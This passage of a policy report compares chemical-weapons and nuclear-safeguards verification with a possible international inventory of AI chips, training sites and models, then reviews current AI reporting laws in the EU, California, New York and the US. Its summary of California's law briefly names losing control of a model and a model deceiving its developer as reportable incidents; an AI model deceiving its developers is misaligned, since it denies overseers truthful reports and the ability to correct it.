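Inspectors nevertheless doubted almost from the beginning that the declaration was complete. Since 2014 they have reported 26 issues with it, 7 of which have been settled, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report to its members. The remaining 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In the May 2026 edition, after 12 years of work, the OPCW still could not call the declaration "accurate and complete".

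Samples from sites that inspectors could visit contained traces of chemicals that Syria's account did not explain, and its figures for production and use were inconsistent. The strongest reason for doubt was that chemical attacks continued. Sarin bombs fell on Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, so Syria had either kept some weapons or made new ones, but the attacks did not show where any remaining bombs were.

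Pressure on Syria did not produce the missing information. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the March 2017 attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. They could also have requested a challenge inspection, but a September 2013 decision already allowed them to name further Syrian sites for the OPCW to inspect. They lacked reliable addresses, safe passage through a civil war and a government willing to answer questions.

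### What access revealed

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. They also interviewed former chemical weapons experts and received documents from the new authorities. In September 2025 the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reported evidence of nerve agents in samples from one site, and information that more than 100 other locations might have been involved in the programme. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) said it had begun a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions, in effect starting the list again.

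Even with a cooperative government, the work was slow. In August 2025, former Syrian experts told the OPCW about a site near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors had to wait for safe conditions and arrived in late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and more than a dozen large storage containers were empty. According to the OPCW's February report, Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

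This could have been carelessness, since the new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. Whatever the cause, five months passed between the tip and the visit, and inspectors may never find out what the cylinders contained.

In March 2026 the OPCW withdrew its staff because of fighting in the region. They returned in the spring, and in May a team visited high-priority undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria. At several of them it found dozens of chemical munitions, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, says the finds included aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

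Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, a newly discovered chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities that held the new finds, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, which limited the danger removed by destroying them. The search continued, and in early November a team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

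Not everyone accepts the official account of these finds. At the Security Council, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame without an adequate investigation, and China's said that the Syrian file should be closed quickly, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's demand for careful checking is reasonable, because Syria's new leaders benefit from evidence against Assad. But inspectors were present for the finds and the weapons match those used in earlier attacks, so it is hard to believe that the old declaration was complete.

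### How much was missing

On the most pessimistic reading, all of the suspected locations belonged to the programme, and Syria declared 26 of at least 126, or about a fifth. But the OPCW says only that the additional locations "may have been involved", and a building where an engineer once held meetings might not have to be declared.

By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four could be declarable. Syria reports a higher figure of 32 visits to suspected sites, but this may include repeat visits to the same site. UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) put the total in January at 19 locations, of which Syria had already declared four and 15 were only suspected. If the share of declared sites was similar in May, roughly a quarter of the suspected sites that inspectors have checked might belong in Syria's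 declaration.

The table applies different rates to 100 suspected sites. Its first row includes only the three facilities that Syria has added since May, each counted as one location.

| Suspected sites that prove declarable | Sites that belonged on the list | Share declared in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 3 facilities added since May 2026 | 29 | 90% |
| A quarter | 51 | 51% |
| Half | 76 | 34% |
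| All | 126 | 21% |

The true figure could be almost anywhere in this range. The rate of one in four may be too low, because the OPCW was still analysing samples and documents and had not finished assessing what it found in May. It may also be too high for the remaining sites, since inspectors have reason to visit the most promising ones first. Until they have visited many more of the 100 sites, "about a fifth" is best read as a lower bound.

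Counting sites also treats a large factory and a shed as equal. Syria gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, so it may have declared most of its stockpile by weight, but what it kept was still enough to kill people in 2017. An AI inventory could fail in the same way if it accounted for 95% of a country's chips but missed the one cluster that mattered.

### Libya, Russia and the United States

Libya joined the convention in early 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi renounced his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard, which burns the skin and lungs, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors watched Libya crush the bombs and then destroy about half of the mustard. Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. That November the new authorities reported a little over a tonne of additional mustard that he had concealed, most of it loaded into several hundred artillery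 shells. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012.

Libya's first declaration covered about 95% of its mustard agent by weight, but it left out the filled munitions, which were the weapons its army could have used at once. Libya is in one respect more worrying than Syria, because the OPCW had not publicly questioned Libya's declaration as it did Syria's. Libya was still hiding some weapons after it had voluntarily renounced them, invited inspectors in and destroyed a good deal of its stockpile.

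Some omissions are unintentional. In late 2002 Albania found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a communist-era bunker. The officials responsible for its chemical weapons declarations had apparently not known about the stock. Albania declared it in 2003 and had destroyed it by 2007. A government that has never surveyed its own ministries and companies could easily omit computing clusters for the same reason.

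The United States shows how well the system can work when a state cooperates over many years. It declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agent at nine storage sites, and inspectors monitored the destruction until the last munition was destroyed in July 2023. Few people seriously suspect a hidden American stockpile, partly because of the inspections, but also because the programme ran on public budgets and Congress, state regulators and local residents argued over it for decades. Even this declaration is not quite complete, because clean-up crews still occasionally dig up old chemical shells, which the government then declares.

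Russia's declared stockpile was larger, at about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement. If Britain is right, Russia had kept a small undeclared programme while inspectors correctly verified the destruction of the declared stockpile.

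### Doubt, addresses and access

Eight states have declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the convention: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. At least two of them, Libya and Syria, deliberately filed incomplete declarations. This rate of one in four comes from a tiny sample and counts only the cases that came to light, but it suggests that an overseer should treat a false declaration as a real possibility, even from a state that has joined voluntarily and let inspectors in.

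Inspectors knew within about a year that something was wrong with Syria's declaration, and they kept saying so for a decade, but they could add the missing weapons only once a new government gave them access to sites, documents and former staff. In Libya, the successor government volunteered the information. No challenge inspection, clarification request or suspension of voting rights led to the hidden weapons in either country.

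The OPCW rewarded Syria's cooperation in July 2026 by restoring its voting rights, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. The original rule required Syria to complete the measures set in 2020 first, and in late May 2026 it had completed none of them. Members had changed the rule in November 2025 to let the Executive Council consider progress. This was probably wise, because a new government that is opening old sites needs a reason to continue. The change also meant that Syria regained its vote before anyone could confirm that its declaration was complete.

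How far this applies to AI depends on the size of the project. Forty-two empty bombs fit in a warehouse, whereas a site with 100,000 chips needs about as much power as a city and a steady supply of parts. An overseer should therefore have a better chance of finding a large data centre without the host state's help. Small sites are closer to the Syrian case, where 14 months passed between the first visits and the discovery of the munitions, even with the government's cooperation. The bombs were still there after that delay, but a developer could finish training a model in the same time.

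## The record of nuclear safeguards

In 1991, nuclear inspectors learned that a government could keep correct accounts while hiding a weapons programme. They have been trying to find what states leave out ever since. An AI inventory would face the same problem, and their record is the longest available test of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspection system, known as safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check its nuclear material.

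### Accounts and detection goals

A state starts by declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. Each plant keeps books on what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare the books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure some of the material themselves. Between visits, seals and cameras record whether anyone has moved it.

The IAEA uses three numbers to decide how closely to inspect nuclear material. The first is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

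The second number is the detection time, which depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The table combines the 2022 estimates of this conversion time with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary for states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
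| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

A state that took metal just after an inspection could therefore have the parts ready before the next one. The estimates assume the state had already built and tested everything else it needed.

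The third number is the detection probability. The IAEA plans its checks for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of finding a diversion, depending on the material and the state. The number of containers to check is approximately:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, so a state would need to empty four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must check 438 cans. They need to check 160 for a 50% chance and 55 for a 20% chance.

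Material is harder to account for in plants that process powders and liquids than in cans, because small measurement errors add up and the books never balance exactly. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year with an overall error (one standard deviation) of 1%, or 8 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm rate of 1%, they should raise the alarm when more than about 19 kg seems to be missing. A real loss of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm only about 9% of the time. For inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting a loss, it would have to reach about 29 kg, or more than three significant quantities.

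These goals were never strict requirements. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA also misses them fairly often. In 2000 it fully met its quantity goal at 88% of 276 facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, and its timeliness goals at 85%, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017).

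All of these figures apply only to material that a state has declared.

### Iraq's second programme

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they confirmed that all the highly enriched uranium fuel there was accounted for.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found an undeclared programme with several thousand staff, which had been enriching uranium since the 1980s. As the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) noted, part of this work took place close to the research the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors had been visiting some buildings at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on the bomb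 in others.

Inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment program because their routine rights covered only agreed points in declared facilities. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but they needed a reason and had little information of their own. Iraq had also chosen an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, so few people were watching for the equipment. Even after they gained new powers, inspectors relied on an Iraqi defector and American intelligence to find it.

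Correct accounts were also less reassuring than they looked. In the autumn of 1990 Iraq started a crash programme to make a single bomb from its declared reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work. If the work had continued, the accounts would have been accurate until Iraq decided to use the fuel.

### How the IAEA began to look for undeclared sites

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. By then it had already found a false declaration by North Korea. The country had declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples from its laboratory showed that it had separated plutonium at least three times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced it would leave the treaty.

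The main product of the reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate, voluntary agreement. It requires a state to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, related research and every building on a nuclear site. Under an AI equivalent, developers would declare data centres under construction and large orders of networking equipment, as well as the chips already in use.

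Inspectors can visit a location under the Protocol with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if the building is on a site they are already inspecting. Such visits are fairly routine, unlike challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors do not have to accuse the state of anything.

Another reform changed when a state has to report a new plant. The original rule required design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could legally spend years building a plant without reporting it. Iran relied on this rule when its enrichment plant at Natanz was revealed in 2002. The revised rule requires a report as soon as the government decides to build. The designers of an AI inventory would also have to choose when projects must be reported, and a rule that applied only when training started could leave an overseer with very little time.

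Environmental sampling is probably the most useful technical change to safeguards. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles they pick up, which are about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A single particle can reveal the uranium's enrichment level. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found traces of enriched uranium. The method works best when inspectors already know which site to sample. Sampling the air, water and soil of a wide area to look for unknown nuclear facilities would first need approval from the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors.

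The IAEA also began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts identify how the state could plausibly obtain material for a bomb, then compare its declarations with inspection results, satellite images and information from other governments. If the state has the Additional Protocol in force and nothing suspicious remains, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

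The IAEA first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999. By its own count, it did so in 2024 for 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, or about 41%. A 2026 European Union statement gave the same number and said that evaluations of another 63 states were under way. For most states with such agreements, inspectors still vouch only for what the government has declared, more than 30 years after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered.

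Even the IAEA's broader conclusion means only that the agency found "no indications" of undeclared material or activities, and it comes without a detection probability. Inspectors can calculate the chance of picking an empty can because they know how many cans there are, but nobody knows how many undeclared sites there are or how likely a given search is to find one.

### How long states kept activities hidden

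The table lists the best-known undeclared nuclear activities by states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the start dates are approximate.

| State and activity | Start | Discovery | Who exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | inspectors with post-war powers, a defector and US intelligence | 9 years |
| North Korea, plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | IAEA inspectors, from samples | 3 years |
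| Iran, centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | an exiled opposition group, in public | 17 years |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | about 2006 | 2009 | US, British and French intelligence | 3 years |
| Libya, uranium work and centrifuges | early 1980s | 2003 | Libya, after talks with the US and Britain | about 20 years |
| Syria, reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | 6 years |
| South Korea, plutonium experiment | 1982 | 2004 | South Korea | 22 years |
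| South Korea, laser enrichment | 2000 | 2004 | South Korea | 4 years |

The median delay is about seven and a half years. North Korea is the only case in which ordinary inspections exposed the activity first, and inspectors found the discrepancy within months of receiving the declaration. Intelligence services or people with inside knowledge played a large part in most of the other cases.

Size alone does not explain the delays. South Korea's experiments involved less than a gram of plutonium and a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium, so they unsurprisingly went unnoticed. But Syria built a reactor, and Iran built underground halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges. The dates also overstate how long some secrets lasted, because intelligence services may know about a site for years before disclosing it. An international body would benefit only once those services shared what they knew.

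South Korea is the most encouraging case for new reporting rules. It brought the Additional Protocol into force in February 2004, and while preparing the wider declaration that the protocol requires, it itself disclosed the experiments. The government said that scientists had carried them out without its knowledge.

The table is seriously biased because it omits programmes that nobody has found. This also biases the delays, since a recent programme can appear only if it was found quickly. One that began in 2015 and stays hidden for 17 years will not appear until 2032. Every activity in the table began by 2006. States may have stopped hiding nuclear programmes since then, or newer ones may still be secret. Past delays have been as long as 22 years, so the table can't show which is true.

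Discovery also did not always stop a programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors caught it.

### Iran after the 2025 strikes

Iran is now the clearest example of what happens to an inventory when inspectors lose access. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, partly by not cooperating over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

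Some inspections resumed later that year. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, but had not been able to visit the bombed ones. The day after that report, Iran ended the agreement on how inspections should work. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

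According to the IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Three of the 22 are units of the Bushehr plant. Iran gave the IAEA no access to the rest during the reporting period and no information on their condition. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. The agency can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in, or where it is.

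At 60% enrichment, those 440.9 kg contain roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). By November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. Iran's explanation, according to the same article, was that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities.

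Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the images did not show what the vehicles were carrying.

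Inspectors call the underlying problem a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning they no longer have an unbroken record of where material has been. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany raised the problem at the board's November meeting. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the last estimate. Bomb damage would complicate this, because Iran could blame the strikes for any shortfall and inspectors might be unable to recover enough material to check.

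Some gaps in inspectors' knowledge are permanent. Iran removed IAEA cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) says it cannot restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. Without a reliable count, inspectors cannot rule out that Iran has installed some centrifuges at an undeclared site. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA says it can give no credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies it again.

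The episode gives AI developers and their governments a reason to be wary of an inventory. The strikes hit plants that Iran had declared, and a state that fears attack will notice that an attacker could use a list of sites to choose targets. Other governments knew about these plants anyway, so the strikes do not imply that anyone misused IAEA information. But a country that relied on secrecy to protect its largest AI data centre would probably be less willing to declare it after 2025 than before.

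### Nuclear material and AI chips

AI chips would be easier for an inspector to account for than uranium in one respect, because they come in whole units and leave no residue like the plutonium dust in pipes. Sampling also works very well, since a large project needs so many chips. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 servers with eight chips each, and inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing if 4,000 chips are missing. Those chips would fill 500 servers, so by the IAEA's formula inspectors need to check only 46 servers at random, whereas in the plutonium store they had to open 438 of 1,000 cans.

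The calculation assumes that an inspector can tell a genuine chip from a dummy and that nobody swaps servers during the visit. Still, checking whether a declaration is correct looks considerably easier for chips than for plutonium.

Completeness is harder to compare, because uranium and plutonium leave traces that can outlast the activity and AI training may not. When inspectors reached the site of Syria's reactor in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building, but samples still contained particles of processed uranium. A data centre uses power and gives off heat while it operates, but samples taken later would not show that a large model had been trained there. If the developer had also moved the chips and deleted its records, the only evidence left might be the model, which fits on a few disks.

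AI chips also have far more lawful users than nuclear material does. Iran, which has one of the most closely watched nuclear programmes in the world, has 22 declared facilities, while Australia has 160 data centres. A kilogram of plutonium in an unexpected place is suspicious, but a shipment of AI chips might be going to a bank or a university. An overseer of AI projects would therefore get far more false alarms and would have to learn to dismiss most of them quickly.

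The use of a computing cluster can also change much faster than the use of nuclear material. The IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes at least three months. A developer can switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training within hours if the network is suitable. A declaration that a cluster is commercial is therefore weak evidence of how it will be used next week. The useful warning time is the length of the training run, which might be three months.

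A gap in access would also do more damage. Inspectors who returned to a site with 40,000 H100s after six months could confirm that all the chips were still there, but their count would not show how the chips had been used. In that time, at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the chips could have done about 2.5×10^26 FLOP, 25 times the EU's threshold. An overseer would need records from the chips or the network that the developer could not alter, and the recording would have to continue while the inspectors were away.

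A significant quantity would also be hard to set for AI. The IAEA's figures, including 8 kg for plutonium, were the same in 2022 as in 2001 because the physics of a bomb has not changed. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, the AI threshold would have to fall just as fast, which is like lowering the plutonium figure from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years.

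The chip supply is an overseer's greatest advantage. Enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to produce, but Iraq, Iran and North Korea all built their own plants, largely in secret. As far as anyone knows, no country has secretly built a factory for the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips. An overseer could therefore start with a fairly good idea of how many exist.

### What carries over to AI

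*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that the nuclear experience helps. Baker considers rules on training with thousands of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips. For each main difficulty, he asks whether some nuclear verification system faced one at least as bad and still worked.

The first difficulty is that states may not want to reveal where their data centres are or let inspectors near valuable software. Baker replies that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, the remaining worries should be no worse than the ones states have already accepted.

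The second is cost. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The third is that AI has no inspectorate, legal powers or habits of cooperation to build on. Baker answers that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole countries. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly when they want to.

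Baker also finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems that states have widely adopted, including safeguards with the Additional Protocol, and says they detected every known attempt at a serious violation. He acknowledges that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Baker counts only a few known attempts. If there were three, a system with a 50% chance of detecting each one would catch all three one time in eight, so a perfect record does not show that the system is good. Baker's count also leaves out any violation the system missed.

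The record also reflects a selection effect, because the Additional Protocol is voluntary and a government that plans to cheat has good reason to stay out. Of the activities in the table, only South Korea's ended with the Protocol in force, and South Korea reported them itself. Libya signed after confessing, and Syria never brought the Protocol into force. Iran stopped applying it in early 2006, at about the time it began building Fordow. So inspectors have had little chance to show whether they can find a secret plant in a state that has accepted the Protocol and is determined to deceive them.

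In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attribute the good odds of detecting nuclear programmes since the Cold War to the difficulty of obtaining weapons material and the visibility of large plants. They do not discuss an AI inventory, but their explanation suggests where the analogy between nuclear programmes and AI might hold, since large training sites are also visible and advanced chips are also hard to make. The analogy would weaken if smaller sites became sufficient for frontier training, or if many countries learned to make the chips.

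Baker partly avoids Vadim Kozyulin's objection about the number of AI users by considering only very large numbers of specialised chips. He adds that his cost estimates hold only if ordinary chips do not offer a way around the rules. Restricting the analysis to large numbers of specialised chips was reasonable in 2023, but it becomes harder to maintain as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

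The pace of reform may be the greatest difficulty. Allison and Herzog note that detection has tended to improve in bursts, after a crisis. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about 4,000-fold in the same length of time. Baker's advice to put flexible powers in place early is sensible, although they would help only in countries that had agreed to them. An AI agreement would need to include visits to undeclared locations and early notice of new sites from the beginning, when states may be least willing to accept them.

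## What AI developers must report today

Frontier developers already report to several governments, so an international body could begin by asking those governments for copies of the reports. That would be much quicker than building a new declaration system. But governments did not design the existing schemes to produce an inventory. The schemes deal mostly with finished models and their risks, and none now in force seems to require developers to list the sites where they train models.

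### Europe's unpublished list

The EU comes closest to having a register of projects. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which can be before training begins. No other law in force appears to require notice that early.

The notice goes to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, and must show how the model meets the threshold. If a developer contests the classification and the Commission rejects its argument, the extra duties still apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so even if every developer followed the rules, they would not yet have reported everything.

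Notices are not public, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began, the Commission did not appear to have published one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September the Commission would not even discuss which versions of models were available in the EU.

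On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received a request, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not released all the names, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The AI Office clearly has some kind of list, since it had to decide which providers to contact and which should get the extra questions. That list may be the best record of frontier developers that any regulator has.

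A developer that fails to report a model now risks substantial penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 3% figure is the larger one for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can also demand access to a model or have the provider withdraw it from the market. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

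The EU's AI Office depends heavily on what developers send it. It has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In March, before the Commission could issue fines, an EU official said that the larger providers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This suggests that the Commission did not have a full count. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the strictest duties rest on self-declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute itself.

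Nobody outside the Commission can measure how many developers notify. Compliance can be roughly measured for a related duty, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab searched for these summaries just after enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one, which puts compliance at about 66%. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers could only count a summary as missing if they knew about the model. Only one of the summaries they found was from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

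### California and New York

California's law took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on publication. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on its website. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the report to include the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report does not have to include the model's training compute or the chips and sites used.

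The law also covers unreleased models, but less directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Only officials with a specific need to know can read these summaries. The state could learn of a powerful internal model from them, but only if the developer has assessed the model and describes it clearly enough to identify.

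Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone is hurt or if the event meets another test, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that sharply raises the risk of catastrophe. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly report on incidents, but its legislature requires the report to be anonymised and aggregated, so it will not help anyone identify projects.

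Developers can also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. The people maintaining an inventory would want that text, but a foreign organization may not have a clear way to get it.

California legislators cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue, while the maximum European fine would be about $300 million. California's penalty would embarrass such a company more than it would hurt it financially, although investors and customers may care about the embarrassment.

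Besides its public list of large developers, New York's law will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York will learn little about where a company trains its models.

### Washington's lost rule and its voluntary schemes

For about a year, the United States had a reporting scheme that was much closer to an inventory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department. Anyone training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the work, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

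The order covered all four parts of an inventory: developers, models, chips and sites. But its reporting threshold for clusters was high, at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision. The owner of a site with 40,000 H100s would not have had to report it.

Companies began reporting in early 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on each company's plans for the next six months. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The department never published the reports, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were. Still, the episode shows that a government can ask for the right information without much new law, and that a later president can end the reporting in a day.

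Current federal schemes are voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access but explicitly does not require a licence. In practice, developers may find it difficult to refuse. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. The public can see very little of it, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, 2026).

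A second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord of September 2026, concerns how companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of the reported commitments covers declaring training runs. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could still help an inventory by checking whether the company's declaration left anything out. The Accord is a promise to the president, and a company that ignores it would not be breaking the law.

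### China and South Korea

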